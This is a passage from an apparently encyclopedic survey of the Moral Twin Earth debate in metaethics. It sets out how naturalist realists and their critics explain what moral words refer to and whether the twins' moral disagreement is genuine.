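Another objection also suggests that role matters. McPherson, drawing on a case of James Dreier's, supposes that the twins have a second word, "drell". They apply it to exactly the acts that have C but never use it to choose, praise or blame. Their word "good" has the same role as ours, though a property other than C regulates it. Arguably their "good" translates our "good" better than "drell" does, which suggests that no connection between a word and a property in the world is enough to give the word the meaning of "good".

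A magnetist can reply that meaning involves more than reference. Eklund imagines Martians who notice our word "right" and introduce "thgir" to stand for whatever "right" refers to. They are curious about which acts are thgir but never recommend anything on that basis. The two words refer to the same property, but "thgir" doesn't seem to be a normative word. The magnetist could say that "drell" differs from "good" in this way, and that magnetism explains only what "good" refers to. But if normative role is part of what makes "good" the word it is, that role might also determine its reference.

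### Reference fixed by normative role

Eklund uses "referential normativity" to mean that a word's normative role settles its referent, so that two words with the same role refer to the same thing. Golub, in *Quasi-naturalism and the Problem of Alternative Normative Concepts*, explains that realists need this to hold only for words with real authority over what people do, such as the moral "wrong" or the "ought" used when everything has been weighed up. Realists can accept that "rude" refers to different behaviour in countries with different rules of etiquette. But if the role of moral words didn't settle what they refer to, two peoples could have rival moral concepts that are equally accurate in their own terms, and realists would have to say whether either set is privileged.

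Referential normativity by itself doesn't explain how a role could pick out a property. Ralph Wedgwood's explanation, which McPherson summarizes, starts from an analogy with the word "and". Suppose a traveller hears people join sentences with an unfamiliar word, "blip", and notices that they follow two rules. They infer "It is cold blip it is raining" from "It is cold" and "It is raining", and they infer each part from the joined sentence. For the first rule never to lead from truth to falsehood, the joined sentence must be true whenever both parts are. For the second, it must be false whenever either part is. The rules together settle when every such sentence is true, so "blip" means "and". The traveller can work this out without finding anything in the world that regulates the word.

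Wedgwood thinks that a rule also gives "ought" its meaning. A person who judges that she ought to do something is thereby committed to intending to do it. The rule leads from a judgement to an intention, and intentions aren't true or false, so he needs another standard for when the rule has worked. He argues that intentions have an aim built into them, which is choiceworthy action. An intention to do something that isn't worth choosing is then incorrect, much as a false belief is. The rule selects a property as follows:

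1. If Ruth judges that she ought to do an act, she is committed to intending to do it.
2. That intention is correct only if the act is choiceworthy.
3. So the rule leads from true judgements to correct intentions only if every act that Ruth "ought" to do is choiceworthy.
4. "Ought" refers to the property that makes the rule work, which is roughly that of being choiceworthy.

Suppose the surgeon's killing the healthy man would have C but isn't worth choosing. If "ought" referred to C, the surgeon could truly judge that he ought to kill the man, and the rule would commit him to an incorrect intention. So "ought" doesn't refer to C, even if C regulates how people on Earth use the word. Otto's word follows the same rule, so it refers to the same property as Ruth's. If it didn't, Wedgwood could say that it was a different word and the dispute was verbal.

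The argument relies heavily on the claim that intention aims at choiceworthy action, which McPherson thinks most needs defending. Intention might have a more modest aim, such as getting the intended thing done, or no aim. If the aim is only to get the thing done, an intention to kill the man succeeds if the surgeon kills him, and the rule no longer favours any property over another.

Horgan and Timmons might also ask what "choiceworthy" refers to, since it is a normative word too. Otto's philosophers could say that intention aims at what *they* call choiceworthy. But Wedgwood's claim is about intention, and people on both planets form intentions. If intention has a single aim wherever it occurs, the two groups of philosophers can't both be right about what that aim is. Wedgwood also isn't a naturalist, so he needn't define choiceworthiness in natural terms, as a naturalist who borrowed his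 argument would have to.

Step 4 also has a smaller gap. The rule would still work if "ought" referred to something narrower, such as being choiceworthy and costing nothing, because every act with that property is choiceworthy. The theory has to rule out properties that are too narrow as well as those that are too broad.

Williams's theory does both. He begins by asking what makes it the case that a person has the beliefs and desires she has. On his view, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes the best sense of what she does in the light of her experience, and this means that it must make her respond as well as possible to the reasons she really has. Making her consistent isn't enough, because people could consistently believe that the world will explode tomorrow, or not care at all what happens to them on future Tuesdays. If someone has seen five hundred emeralds, all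 green, and this gives her reason to expect the next one to be green, then it is better to interpret her as expecting green emeralds than grue ones.

For the role of "wrong", Williams assumes that judging an act wrong makes a person blame whoever did it, unless there was an excuse, and that judging it not wrong prevents her from blaming them. His example is Sally, whose word we can write as W. She learns that Harry cheated in his exams, judges that this was W, and blames him. She also learns that he voted tactically, judges that this was not W, and doesn't blame him. Williams considers what W might refer to:

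1. If W refers to moral wrongness, Sally's reactions make sense. The wrongness of an unexcused act is a reason to blame someone for it, and the fact that an act isn't wrong is a reason not to.
2. If W refers to something that an act can have without being wrong, the first reaction doesn't make sense. Suppose that utilitarianism is false. Then the fact that Harry's cheating failed to maximize pleasure isn't in itself a good reason to blame him.
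3. If W refers to something too narrow, such as being deceptive out of self-interest, the second reaction doesn't make sense. Tactical voting might be wrong in some other way, so the fact that it isn't deceptive doesn't settle whether to blame Harry for it.
4. Only moral wrongness makes sense of both reactions, so W refers to wrongness.

The argument doesn't depend on what Sally thinks wrongness is. Williams assumes for illustration that an act is wrong if it violates Kant's moral law, though he invites utilitarians to substitute their own view. On his assumption, Sally could be a utilitarian who works out how much pleasure each act produces before calling it W. She would then have a false theory of wrongness, but her word would still refer to wrongness. If Ruth's and Otto's peoples both use "wrong" to assign blame, their words refer to whatever wrongness really is.

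The theory also gives a better interpretation of the egoists. If their word "wrong" referred to acting against one's own interests, they would be blaming people merely for being imprudent, which isn't a good reason to blame anyone. It makes more sense to interpret them as blaming people for acting wrongly, but as being badly mistaken about which acts are wrong.

Williams acknowledges that he has to assume that the link with blame outweighs everything else in a person's psychology that might favour another interpretation. He also has to assume that everyone has reason to blame wrongdoers, whatever they want or care about. Boyd and Railton think that moral reasons depend on aims that most human beings share. Williams says that if they are right, his argument still works for people who have those aims, however much their moral views differ. But it wouldn't cover Martians who lack those aims,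 even if their word "wrong" had the same role as ours.

He assumes that role fixes reference and uses the argument to show how this could be explained, not to support the assumption. Philosophers who deny that role fixes reference can treat the argument as a reason to reject his theory of mind. The explanation also won't appeal to someone who doubts that there are objective reasons to blame anyone, since it relies on such reasons from the start.

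Golub reports a different worry from Eklund. Even if two words with exactly the same role must refer to the same thing, two words with slightly different roles might not, and they could still compete to guide what people do. Horgan and Timmons's twins, for example, are more prone to guilt than we are and less prone to sympathy, so calling an act wrong may lead them to blame themselves where it would lead us to pity the victim. Williams offers the beginnings of a reply, suggesting that words with different roles could refer to the same property. One community might use "wrong" mainly to assign blame and another mainly to decide what to do, and wrongness could be the only property that makes sense of either practice. Whether it is depends on what people have reason to do and to feel.

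On Wedgwood's and Williams's theories, the shared property may again be one that nobody's practice follows. Sally's whole community could misjudge almost every act and still refer to wrongness, as long as they blame people for what they judge to be wrong. Williams would probably welcome this, because he wants reference to survive dramatic changes in moral opinion. But Boyd's theory explained both how we can talk about wrongness and how we can know about it, while a theory that fixes the reference of "wrong" by its role may explain only how we can talk about it.

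### What the shared property could be

Magnetism and the theories based on role try to explain how the twins' words could refer to the same property, but they leave open which property this could be. Schroeder (2019) argues in *A Common Subject for Ethics*, published in 2021, that philosophers have run these two questions together. He calls the second the Common Subject Problem. It would remain even if we could easily explain how moral words get their reference.

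His main example is the hypothesis that being wrong just is failing to bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over pain in the long run. This makes good sense of the classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who turned to consequences whenever they faced a moral question. It fits Judith Jarvis Thomson much less well. She wrote famous papers on abortion and self-defence and based her views on people's rights, so the hypothesis would mean that she badly misunderstood the property she wrote several books about.

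False beliefs alone wouldn't be a problem. For most of history people thought that water was an element, and they must sometimes have mistaken clear spirits for it. But they were usually right about which liquids were water, because their false theories didn't affect how they recognized it. Thomson's case is different because she often disregarded an act's long-term effects when deciding whether it was wrong. If those effects are all that matters, her method was very unreliable. Yet she obviously knew a good deal about morality, for example that it is generally wrong to kill innocent people or to break promises, and she didn't learn all of it from others. So Schroeder thinks "wrong" must refer to something that people with very different methods could all know a fair amount about.

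Realists have a reason to deny that "good" refers to a property that nobody's moral practice tracks. If it referred to a property so remote from what people call "good" that their methods never led them to it, nobody would know that cruelty is bad, and almost everyone is more certain that cruelty is bad than of any theory of reference. A realist can therefore require some fit between reference and practice without making reference depend on convergence. This reason applies less clearly to imaginary peoples, since we are not as confident that they know anything about morality.

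One utilitarian reply to Schroeder's challenge is that Thomson inherited the general truths from her elders, who had learned from experience that killing and promise-breaking usually cause misery. Schroeder thinks that this could account for rough generalizations but not for her knowledge that a particular act was wrong. Her elders could not have told her, for example, whether her cousin wronged her last week. A more promising reply is that people form moral judgements in several ways, some of them reliable. Perhaps Thomson's sympathy with other people's pleasures and pains led her to the truth, while her other ways of judging misled her.

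That reply depends on facts about psychology, and which facts matter varies with the moral theory. A utilitarian must assume that sympathy influenced Thomson, while a Kantian must assume that Bentham had some sense of whether everyone could act as he proposed to act. Schroeder concludes that some properties are better candidates than others for what everyone has been talking about. He calls philosophers who look for the best candidate Uniters, and contrasts them with Dividers, who think there is no single property, and Deflaters, who don't see a serious problem.

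One candidate is the ideal observer theory, on which an act is wrong if a perfectly informed, rational and impartial observer would disapprove of it. On this theory, Ruth and Otto make different guesses about the same observer. Ruth thinks the observer would care most about the five patients, and Otto thinks the observer would be horrified by the killing. A small mistake about how the observer would react could lead either of them to a very different moral theory, so large disagreements wouldn't show that one of them was using a hopeless method. Schroeder finds the same advantage in the view that the balance of reasons makes acts right or wrong. People may be good at noticing reasons but bad at weighing them when they conflict, which would explain why easy cases cause so little trouble.

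The obvious objection is that Ruth and Otto could disagree about what makes an observer ideal, so the same problem arises for the word "ideal". Schroeder replies that nobody needs to accept the ideal observer theory, or even think about ideal observers. People only need to try to be informed, rational and impartial when they think about what is wrong, because this brings them closer to the observer's point of view. He allows that "ideal" may raise a common subject problem of its own, and he expects it to have a similar solution.

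He admits that people who don't try to be impartial would be a difficulty for the theory. He suggests that any moral knowledge they have might come from others, or from some part of their thinking that happens to be reliable. Horgan and Timmons say too little about Otto's people to show whether they try to be impartial, but Otto's people think about one another's well-being, so they probably do. Williams's egoists probably don't. If the egoists still contradict us when they call a generous act wrong, that must be because of the role of their word, since their way of thinking about right and wrong does not resemble an ideal observer's.

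## Whether the twins can disagree while referring to different properties

A naturalist may not want to believe in metaphysically privileged properties, or in a single aim that every intention has, just so that Ruth and Otto refer to the same property. The alternative is to accept that Ruth's "good" refers to C and Otto's to D. According to Horgan and Timmons, it follows that the two don't really disagree about the surgeon. Some of their critics accept this and think it isn't a problem for naturalism. Others reply that two people can disagree even if their words refer to different things.

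### Accepting that they don't disagree

Levy thinks that Horgan and Timmons's story leaves out too much, and that the challenge to realism fades once somebody fills in the details. He sketches two ways to fill them in. The twins don't disagree with us in either version, and in one of them this is because they agree with us.

Andrea Viggiano instead tries to explain why readers think they see a disagreement. As Kavetski (2023) reports the argument in *Uma defesa do Argumento da Terra gêmea Moral*, readers are to suppose that consequentialism has prevailed on Earth, but they live at a time when nobody can rule out deontology, so they listen to Otto as somebody who might be right. Like Merli, Viggiano thinks that people who had completed moral inquiry would judge differently. If they knew that right acts are those that maximize pleasure, as surely as educated people now know that water is H2O,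 they would say that the people of Moral Twin Earth were talking about something other than rightness.

Rubin (2014), in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, defends Horgan and Timmons against critics who attribute the intuition that the twins disagree to missing details or readers' ignorance. Kavetski retells his counterexample to Viggiano. On another planet, moral inquiry has ended in a theory so hostile to consequentialism that it forbids people to help one another. Its inhabitants say it would be wrong to save an innocent stranger's life, even if doing so required no sacrifice. Nobody on Earth takes that theory seriously, so our present uncertainty can't explain why we still seem to disagree with them. Kavetski adds a planet whose final theory permits slavery, and compares a meeting between its people and us to an argument in 1850 between a defender of slavery and an abolitionist.

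Viggiano could reply that people who forbid help aren't talking about morality. Kavetski answers with an idea from Folke Tersman. If someone thought that being schizophrenic consisted partly in having a university degree, we would conclude that he meant something else by "schizophrenic". We are far more tolerant in ethics, where we count people's opinions as moral even when they are wildly wrong. This fairly describes how people treat their moral opponents, and a theory on which abolitionists and slaveholders were talking about different things would be hard to accept.

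Someone who accepts that the twins' dispute is verbal must also address Merli's point that the twins would still have to choose whether to be guided by C or D. In most verbal disputes, such as one between people who call the same drink "soda" and "pop", nothing is left to decide once everyone understands the words.

### Translation without a shared referent

In *Milk, honey, and the good life on moral Twin Earth*, Copp (2000) accepts that the twins disagree, and that almost everyone can see it, but rejects the assumption that they must therefore be referring to the same property. C and D overlap a great deal, since consequentialists and deontologists agree about most acts, and a translator doesn't need a perfect match. Copp compares translation to filling a police line-up, where the people chosen only have to look roughly like the suspect. Our "right" may therefore be the best English translation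 of "right" on Moral Twin Earth, even though the two words express different properties. The words differ in meaning in the sense philosophers usually prefer, but Copp thinks they share a meaning in another sense.

Both peoples use the word to guide conduct, which helps explain how they can disagree while referring to different properties. Suarez (2021), in *Theory-Indexed Moral Contextualism*, illustrates this part of Copp's argument with the example of lying to save a life. People on Earth will tell their children to do it and people on Moral Twin Earth will tell theirs not to, so their judgements conflict in practice.

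Horgan and Timmons replied in the same volume of *Synthese* with *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000), which maintains that Copp's efforts only make the naturalist's difficulties more obvious. Their main objection, as Suarez reports it, is that a shared meaning lets the naturalist avoid conceptual relativism but not ordinary relativism. If Ruth's word refers to C and Otto's to D, their claims about the surgeon can still both be true.

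The objection is strong. A woman in Lisbon can say "It's raining here" and her brother in Oslo can say "It isn't raining here" without disagreeing, because "here" refers to a different place for each of them, although any translator would treat their words alike. Copp has to explain why the twins can disagree using "good" when the siblings don't disagree using "here", and the quality of the translation doesn't explain it.

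Geirsson objects that Copp's account gives the wrong result for Putnam's original story. Copp suggests that the meaning of a word such as "milk" might depend on what milk does rather than on what it is made of. But H2O and XYZ do the same things on their planets, so on this account our "water" is the best translation of the Twin Earth word. Copp should then say that Oscar and his double disagree about the glass, which hardly anyone believes. This is awkward for Copp because in *Referring to Moral Properties* (2007) he requires naturalists to apply a general theory of reference to moral words, not one made up for the purpose. Geirsson's other example, in which all our fuel and lubricants one day come from soybeans, is weaker. He says that our descendants' word "oil" would then refer to something different from ours, but people already call what they press from soybeans "oil".

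Kavetski thinks that Copp hasn't produced a case of disagreement without a shared subject, because the disagreement depends entirely on the overlap between C and D. He also doubts that the overlap explains our intuition, because we also seem to disagree with the slaveholding planet, where he sees no significant overlap. That planet isn't a very good test, since Kavetski specifies only that its people permit slavery, and they might agree with us about nearly everything else. Rubin's planet, on which helping people is wrong, is a better test because it must differ from ours in a great many cases.

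Suarez accepts ordinary relativism, on which a moral claim is true or false relative to a moral theory, much as "It's raining here" is true or false relative to a place. People with different theories can therefore both be right. Suarez cites experiments by Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe, who found that people are less sure that one of two disputants must be wrong when the two come from very different cultures. To show that such disputes can still be substantive, Suarez borrows a test from Eli Hirsch. Suppose that people in one region say that the dead have "died", while a visitor's people insist on "passed away". The visitor could silently translate one phrase into the other without anyone noticing, so the difference is merely verbal. But if his people think that the dead sleep for three days and then wake up, silent translation would not hide the difference for long, so it is substantive.

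Ruth can take the same test. Suppose she moves to Moral Twin Earth and silently translates "good" as "conforms to the universal moral law". She can now agree with everything her neighbours say about what is good. But when the ethics committee votes on the surgeon's plan, she will vote for it, and they will be appalled. So her difference from them isn't merely verbal. This doesn't help a realist, though, because the difference that remains after translation is in how Ruth and her neighbours choose. Copp concedes that his kind of naturalism has difficulty accounting for the normativity of moral claims, meaning their authority over what people do. He treats this as a separate problem, but Ruth's vote suggests that the two problems are much the same.

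### Using a word for something it doesn't refer to

Geirsson thinks that disagreement depends on what people *use* their words to refer to, which can differ from what the words themselves refer to. For example, someone at a party looks at Phil, whose martini glass actually contains water, and says that the man drinking a martini is over six feet tall. The only person drinking a martini is standing behind Phil, so the speaker's words refer to that person. But the listener knows who is meant and answers that Phil is shorter than that. They disagree about Phil's height even though "Phil" and "the man drinking a martini" refer to different people.

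Geirsson thinks the same can happen on Twin Earth. Thirsty travellers from Earth ask for water, and their hosts bring them XYZ. The travellers praise its taste, and later argue with their hosts about why the water in a certain river is killing the salmon. Everyone in this argument is talking about the liquid in the river. Geirsson then imagines a traveller to Moral Twin Earth. If she stays long enough, she will gradually come to use "good" for whatever her neighbours use it for, or she could decide to do so when she arrives. She doesn't have to know which property this is. From then on, she and her neighbours are talking about the same property, and they can disagree about what has it.

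In *Moral Twin Earth* (2003), Geirsson reports his intuition that the twins' words refer to different properties and that the twins can still disagree. He isn't defending Boyd, whose theory he rejects on other grounds. He thinks "good" may even turn out to be like "phlogiston", the name of a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Chemists seriously disagreed about phlogiston although it doesn't exist.

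Geirsson's explanation covers too few disagreements. Ruth knows that killing the man would lack D. If she decided to use "good" for the property that Otto's people use it for, and then learned that this was D, she would have to agree that the killing isn't good. But the disagreement that Horgan and Timmons describe survives this discovery. It also seems to exist before Ruth has adopted anybody's usage. Rubin finds Geirsson's reply no more satisfactory than Merli's suggestion that the twins disagree only about what to do.

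David Plunkett and Tim Sundell proposed in 2013 that the twins disagree about which concept to use. Such disputes are common. Suppose two parents at a school with a sports budget argue over whether chess is a sport. Both know how people play chess. One uses "sport" for any organized contest of skill, and the other uses it only for contests that take physical effort, so each speaks truly, given how he uses the word. But they aren't confused, and a dictionary wouldn't end the argument, because the school will spend the money on whatever it calls a sport. Each parent is recommending his own use of the word. Similarly, when Ruth calls the killing good and Otto denies it, each may be recommending a concept for the hospital to use in deciding who gets a new kidney.

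In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow assume that the twins don't take themselves to be arguing about words. Ruth cares that Otto overlooks what she considers strong reasons to save five lives, and doesn't much care which meanings his people attach to which sounds. Plunkett and Sundell could answer that people needn't realize what kind of dispute they are having. The two parents, for example, would probably say that they were arguing about chess.

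A greater difficulty is that the twins may be unable to settle their dispute the way the parents can, by asking which use of "sport" would be better for the school. The twins can ask which concept they *should* use, but "should" is a normative word too, and it might refer to different properties on the two planets. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes a related point about a visitor who knows all the moral truths as both planets would express them. She still has to decide which set of truths to consult. If a fact settles which concept she should use, the realist needs at least one normative word that refers to the same thing on both planets. If no fact settles it, the twins' dispute is only a clash of attitudes, and the expressivist has explained it.

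### Conflicting beliefs behind compatible sentences

Elliott and Isserow locate the conflict in the twins' beliefs. In their terms, two people disagree when they have incompatible beliefs about some question, and they have a dispute when they try to express a disagreement in conversation. People can disagree even when they fail to express the disagreement. For example, someone may disagree with a lecture, word his objection badly in question time, and find out that what he said was consistent with everything in the lecture, but he won't conclude that he agreed with it all along.

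Their examples feature Kano and Sonya, two characters from a video game whose fighters come from different worlds. In one, Kano says that it's fine to torture puppies for fun. Sonya is horrified until she learns that in his language "torture" means "play with", so their dispute is merely verbal. In another, he says that it's fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and in his language "conscious" means "able to speak". They misunderstand each other here too, but they still disagree, because Kano thinks it permissible to torture anything that can speak, which includes people, and Sonya thinks it isn't.

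In a third example, both speakers may even be saying something true. Kano has told Sonya that their match will start the next time it rains. He sees storm clouds in the east and says the match will begin soon, and she replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Her sentence doesn't contradict his, but both know that a west wind will carry the clouds away, so she has told him that he is wrong.

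Elliott and Isserow think that the twins are in a similar position. Their own example is about giving to charity, but the argument works in the same way for the surgeon:

1. Ruth believes that killing the man is good, in her sense of the word. She also believes that what is good in this sense is what people have the weightiest reasons to do, leaving self-interest aside.
2. So she believes that the surgeon has the weightiest reasons of this kind to kill the man.
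3. Otto believes that killing the man isn't good, in his sense of the word, and he connects goodness in his sense with the weightiest reasons just as Ruth does.
4. So he believes that the surgeon doesn't have the weightiest reasons of this kind to kill the man.
5. The beliefs in steps 2 and 4 contradict each other.

Both twins' claims about goodness can be true. But at least one twin has a false belief about the surgeon's reasons, and therefore about how goodness, in that twin's sense of the word, bears on what to do.

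Unlike Merli's proposal about the last "ought" before action, this one doesn't need expressivism, because the conflict is between beliefs. But it requires "reason" to refer to the same thing on both planets. Elliott and Isserow argue that people could have the concept of a reason without any moral concepts. They imagine a society of amoral people who think only about how to get what they want and what to believe, and who sometimes have to weigh the two against each other. The difference between the planets' moral theories therefore needn't affect what the twins mean by "reason".

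The argument creates a problem for the naturalist. Suppose Otto is right about the surgeon's reasons. Ruth's "good" still refers to C, so it is still true that killing the man would be "good" as she uses the word, but C doesn't give people the reasons she thinks it does. A whole planet could then have a true moral theory whose truths didn't matter in the way its people thought they did, which is less than realists usually want from moral truth.

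Horgan and Timmons could also change the story so that "reason" and "ought" refer to different properties on the two planets. Elliott and Isserow reply that the two peoples are supposed to be very similar, so their words for reasons probably refer to the same thing. Even if the words don't, Elliott and Isserow argue that the two peoples must have conflicting beliefs about the non-normative world, because both connect "ought" with action and feeling in the same way but apply it to different acts.

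It is hard to see what these conflicting beliefs would be. Ruth and Otto agree on every natural fact about the surgeon, his patients and the consequences of the killing. They may both believe that people usually feel guilty about doing what they ought not to do. But that could be true of Ruth's people in her sense of "ought" and of Otto's people in his, since Horgan and Timmons allow that the two peoples differ in temperament. Their beliefs would then be about different populations and wouldn't conflict, although the twins would still seem to disagree.

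*Moral Kombat* does refute one part of Horgan and Timmons's case. They had said that, on analytic naturalism, people with a different moral theory couldn't have our moral concepts, and that this made the view chauvinistic. Elliott and Isserow answer that having a concept means being able to tell the situations it fits from those it doesn't. English speakers could do this for schadenfreude before they borrowed the German word. If Ruth knows how "good" relates to the other terms of her own theory, she can understand a theory that relates those terms differently. She could define Otto's word without using any moral terms, by the procedure that Horgan and Timmons themselves borrow from Lewis. She must be able to do something like this, or she could never disagree with the morality of her own community.

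### Cases with only one person

In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (2019), Sinhababu tries to make Horgan and Timmons's point without relying on disagreement between the twins. He allows that the twins may have no moral disagreement and instead attacks what the causal theory implies about which moral claims are true. If he succeeds, the debate about disagreement matters less.

In his main example, an astronaut wakes up after a spaceship crash. An alien nurse tells him that he comes from one of two nearly identical planets, C-Earth and D-Earth, neither of which knows about the other. The aliens had meant to find out which by asking him moral questions, but the crash may have damaged the part of his brain that makes moral judgements. The nurse asks him anyway whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge, killing him, to stop a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. The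 astronaut is sure that it would be wrong. The nurse tells him that people on D-Earth agree with him. People on C-Earth think it right to push the man, and after thousands of years of thoughtful debate they have organized their society around consequentialism. Aggregate happiness regulates their moral concepts, while treating people as ends in themselves regulates those on D-Earth. The nurse then checks on the investigation of his ship and tells him that he is from C-Earth.

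According to the causal theory, the astronaut now knows enough to conclude that pushing the man is right, because "right" refers to the property that regulates its use in his community. Sinhababu thinks he would not draw this conclusion. People do draw such conclusions with other words. If the nurse told someone that his memories were scrambled and that XYZ regulated "water" where he came from, he would accept that water is XYZ. If he remembered his friend Ben as short, but learned that his use of the name "Ben" traced back to a tall man, he would accept that Ben is tall. But the astronaut's planet of origin seems irrelevant to whether it is wrong to push a man to his death. Consequentialist readers can replace C-Earth with a planet where "right" applies to killing strangers.

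The astronaut has a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the causal theory, since anyone who hears that an accident may have damaged his moral judgement should trust it less. A defender of Boyd could therefore say that the astronaut ought to waver, and that he wouldn't be unreasonable to accept the considered opinion of his own planet. But the causal theory makes the stronger claim that the investigators' news settles the matter, as it would for water. The astronaut could also ask why he should trust the considered opinion of C-Earth over that of D-Earth, whose people have debated just as thoughtfully. Being born on C-Earth isn't a strong reason to do so.

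None of the replies about disagreement helps here. The astronaut isn't recommending a way of using "right" to anyone, and there is no second speaker for him to translate or misunderstand. Merli's and Copp's distinction between moral questions and the question of what to do would let him think, "It's morally right to push the man, but I don't care that much about morality." Sinhababu objects that this has the astronaut give up his moral belief too quickly, since he has no reason to accept even the first half of that thought. Analytic naturalists have a similar problem. If the nurse described each planet's common moral beliefs, and the roles these give to "right" picked out different properties, the astronaut's word would refer to whatever fitted the role on C-Earth, but learning this wouldn't seem to settle his question either.

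In Sinhababu's other case, Grim Arc, a student of philosophy learns that the properties of gender, class and race have influenced moral judgements for thousands of years. She expects these influences to fade, until politicians start winning elections by promoting them. She then wonders whether they might be the strongest influence on moral concepts over the whole of time. If they were, Sinhababu says, the causal theory implies that sexism and racism would be right. If he found out that XYZ had regulated "water" all along, he would believe that water is XYZ, but no discovery about what regulates "right" would make him believe that racism is right.

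This case threatens Boyd's theory less than the astronaut's does, because his condition on reference requires a tendency towards truth and not just a strong influence. Racists could meet it only if they kept refining their moral opinions until these accurately tracked what served their own race. Boyd would probably doubt that this could happen among people who need one another's help. He couldn't give the same reply to the nurse's case, because the people of C-Earth have reasoned carefully for millennia under the influence of the property that regulates their word.

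Hambly (2024), in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, considers whether one person's thoughts at different times are about the same thing. The argument adapts a story by Paul Boghossian. Someone moves Peter from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth without his noticing. After a while, his thoughts about the local "water" are about XYZ, while his memories of Earth are still about H2O. He looks at a lake, remembers one on Earth, and concludes that there is water in both. If Putnam is right about "water", Peter has made a simple mistake in logic, because the word refers to different things in his two premises. He has equivocated, like someone who argues that since fishermen sit on banks and banks lend money, fishermen sit on things that lend money.

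Hambly's Simon moves to a planet where a different property regulates "ought", which people there use just as we do to deliberate, advise and criticize. Simon settles in and then reasons as follows:

1. James did what he ought to do. (Simon has just watched him do it.)
2. John did what he ought to do. (Simon remembers this from Earth.)
3. So James and John have each done what they ought to do at least once.

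On the causal theory, Simon equivocates too, because he now has two concepts for "ought", each with its own reference. Hambly finds it highly plausible that Simon doesn't equivocate. If he doesn't, the two concepts refer to the same thing, or are one concept, even though different properties regulate them. Hambly doesn't use the same reasoning against Putnam, because it's less clear that Peter's inference is sound. What "water" refers to plausibly depends on what was in the lakes when people introduced the word. If "ought" worked like that, the people who introduced it couldn't at first have been wrong about what they ought to do.

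One objection is that Simon would notice the difference. XYZ looks exactly like H2O, but people on the new planet will tell him he ought to do things that nobody on Earth would recommend. Hambly replies that Simon needn't conclude that they have a different concept, since we don't usually conclude this when people around us have strange moral opinions. Simon could also easily adopt his neighbours' opinions, as people who move to another country often do.

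The argument is particularly damaging to Geirsson, who relies on a traveller who gradually comes to refer to whatever her new neighbours refer to. Simon is such a traveller, so on Geirsson's account his word has changed its reference without his noticing. Copp's appeal to shared meaning doesn't help either. "Here" keeps its meaning when somebody travels from Lisbon to Oslo, but she would still be reasoning badly if she concluded from "It was raining here" and "It is raining here" that it had rained twice in the same place.

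People who already doubt Horgan and Timmons's intuition may doubt Hambly's too. A convinced causal theorist will say that Simon seems to reason well only because readers forget what the story stipulates about his two concepts. It may help to imagine that he has changed his opinion. On Earth he thought that John ought to break a promise to help more people, but he now thinks that James ought to keep one in much the same circumstances. If an old friend reminded him about John, he would surely say that he used to be wrong, or that he is wrong now. He wouldn't accept that both opinions were true and that only his subject had changed. Hambly doesn't use this version, and Elliott and Isserow could try to explain Simon's disagreement with his former self as they explain the quarrel between Ruth and Otto. They can't explain the inference about James and John this way, because Simon holds both premises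 at once and sees no conflict between them.

The replies about disagreement therefore do little to help a naturalist who wants to keep Boyd's theory of reference. They do weaken Horgan and Timmons's own argument, which needs the premise that people can't really disagree unless their words share a referent. But they were supposed to make it harmless to say that "good" refers to C on Earth and to D on Moral Twin Earth. The cases of the astronaut and Simon show that this claim also has implausible consequences for what a single person should believe and which of his inferences are valid.

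The reply that the words co-refer after all does carry over. If a reference magnet attracts both of Simon's uses of "ought", he doesn't equivocate. Hambly answers that a causal theorist can't easily use magnets. On one interpretation of Dunaway and McPherson's proposal, normative properties are privileged because they explain ordinary facts, as when injustice explains why a society is unstable. Hambly takes a reply from an unpublished paper by Rubin. Suppose that justice is a Kantian property on Earth and a rule-utilitarian one on the other planet, where an institution is just if it follows the rules that would do the most good. Grossly unequal societies will be unjust by both standards, so injustice can explain instability equally well in both places, and neither property is a better candidate for the magnet. On the other interpretation, the privileged properties are those that explain why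 people ought to do what they ought to do. The best normative theory, rather than causes, then largely determines what "ought" refers to.

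## Whether the intuition about the twins is widespread and counts as evidence

Most replies to Horgan and Timmons treat readers' reactions to Ruth and Otto as evidence about the word "good", and dispute only what the evidence shows. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the reactions are not evidence about meaning, so a naturalist doesn't have to explain them. It is also unclear how many people react as Horgan and Timmons expect. Several philosophers have run relevant surveys, and the answers are divided.

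### Whether English speakers can tell what the twins mean

Horgan and Timmons compare their evidence to speakers' judgements about grammar, but Dowell points out that linguists ask people about their own language. Horgan and Timmons ask English speakers about a language that nobody on Earth speaks, whose words only look and sound like English ones.

Anyone who describes Otto as using the word "good" seems to assume already that he means what we mean, because linguists usually count words that differ in meaning, such as the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money, as two words. Dowell therefore rewrites the story so that people on Moral Twin Earth use a word "G" much as we use "good". Readers then have to decide whether Otto, who says killing the man would not be G, disagrees with Ruth, who says it would be good.

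Horgan and Timmons can answer that Putnam's story involves a foreign language too, and that most philosophers trust their reactions to it. Dowell replies that Putnam's readers only have to apply their own word. They learn that Twin Earth's lakes contain XYZ and decline to call it water. Readers of the moral story must compare words from two languages and judge whether they mean the same, or whether speakers could use them to contradict each other.

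On a familiar account of competence, which Dowell calls Intensionalism, anyone who has mastered the word "water" knows implicitly what a liquid must be like, in any environment, to count as water, and her judgments about strange liquids reveal this knowledge. But she can know this without knowing how similar a foreign word must be to "water", or in what respects, to have the same meaning. Dowell's example is the word "elm". A gardener who orders an elm and gets one is competent with the word, even if she has no idea what a word in an imaginary language would need to share with "elm" to mean the same. Horgan and Timmons need speakers to have this extra knowledge about "good".

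Dowell thinks the way children learn words makes it very unlikely that competence with a moral word requires knowing which foreign words would match it. By the end of high school the average child has learned about 60,000 words, many of them from a single encounter. If an experimenter shows a child one familiar object and one unfamiliar object and asks for one of them by a new name, the child reliably picks the unfamiliar one. Children learn moral words early, so if competence with "wrong" required this knowledge, a small child who understood that it was wrong to hit her brother would need the skills of a linguist deciphering an unknown language.

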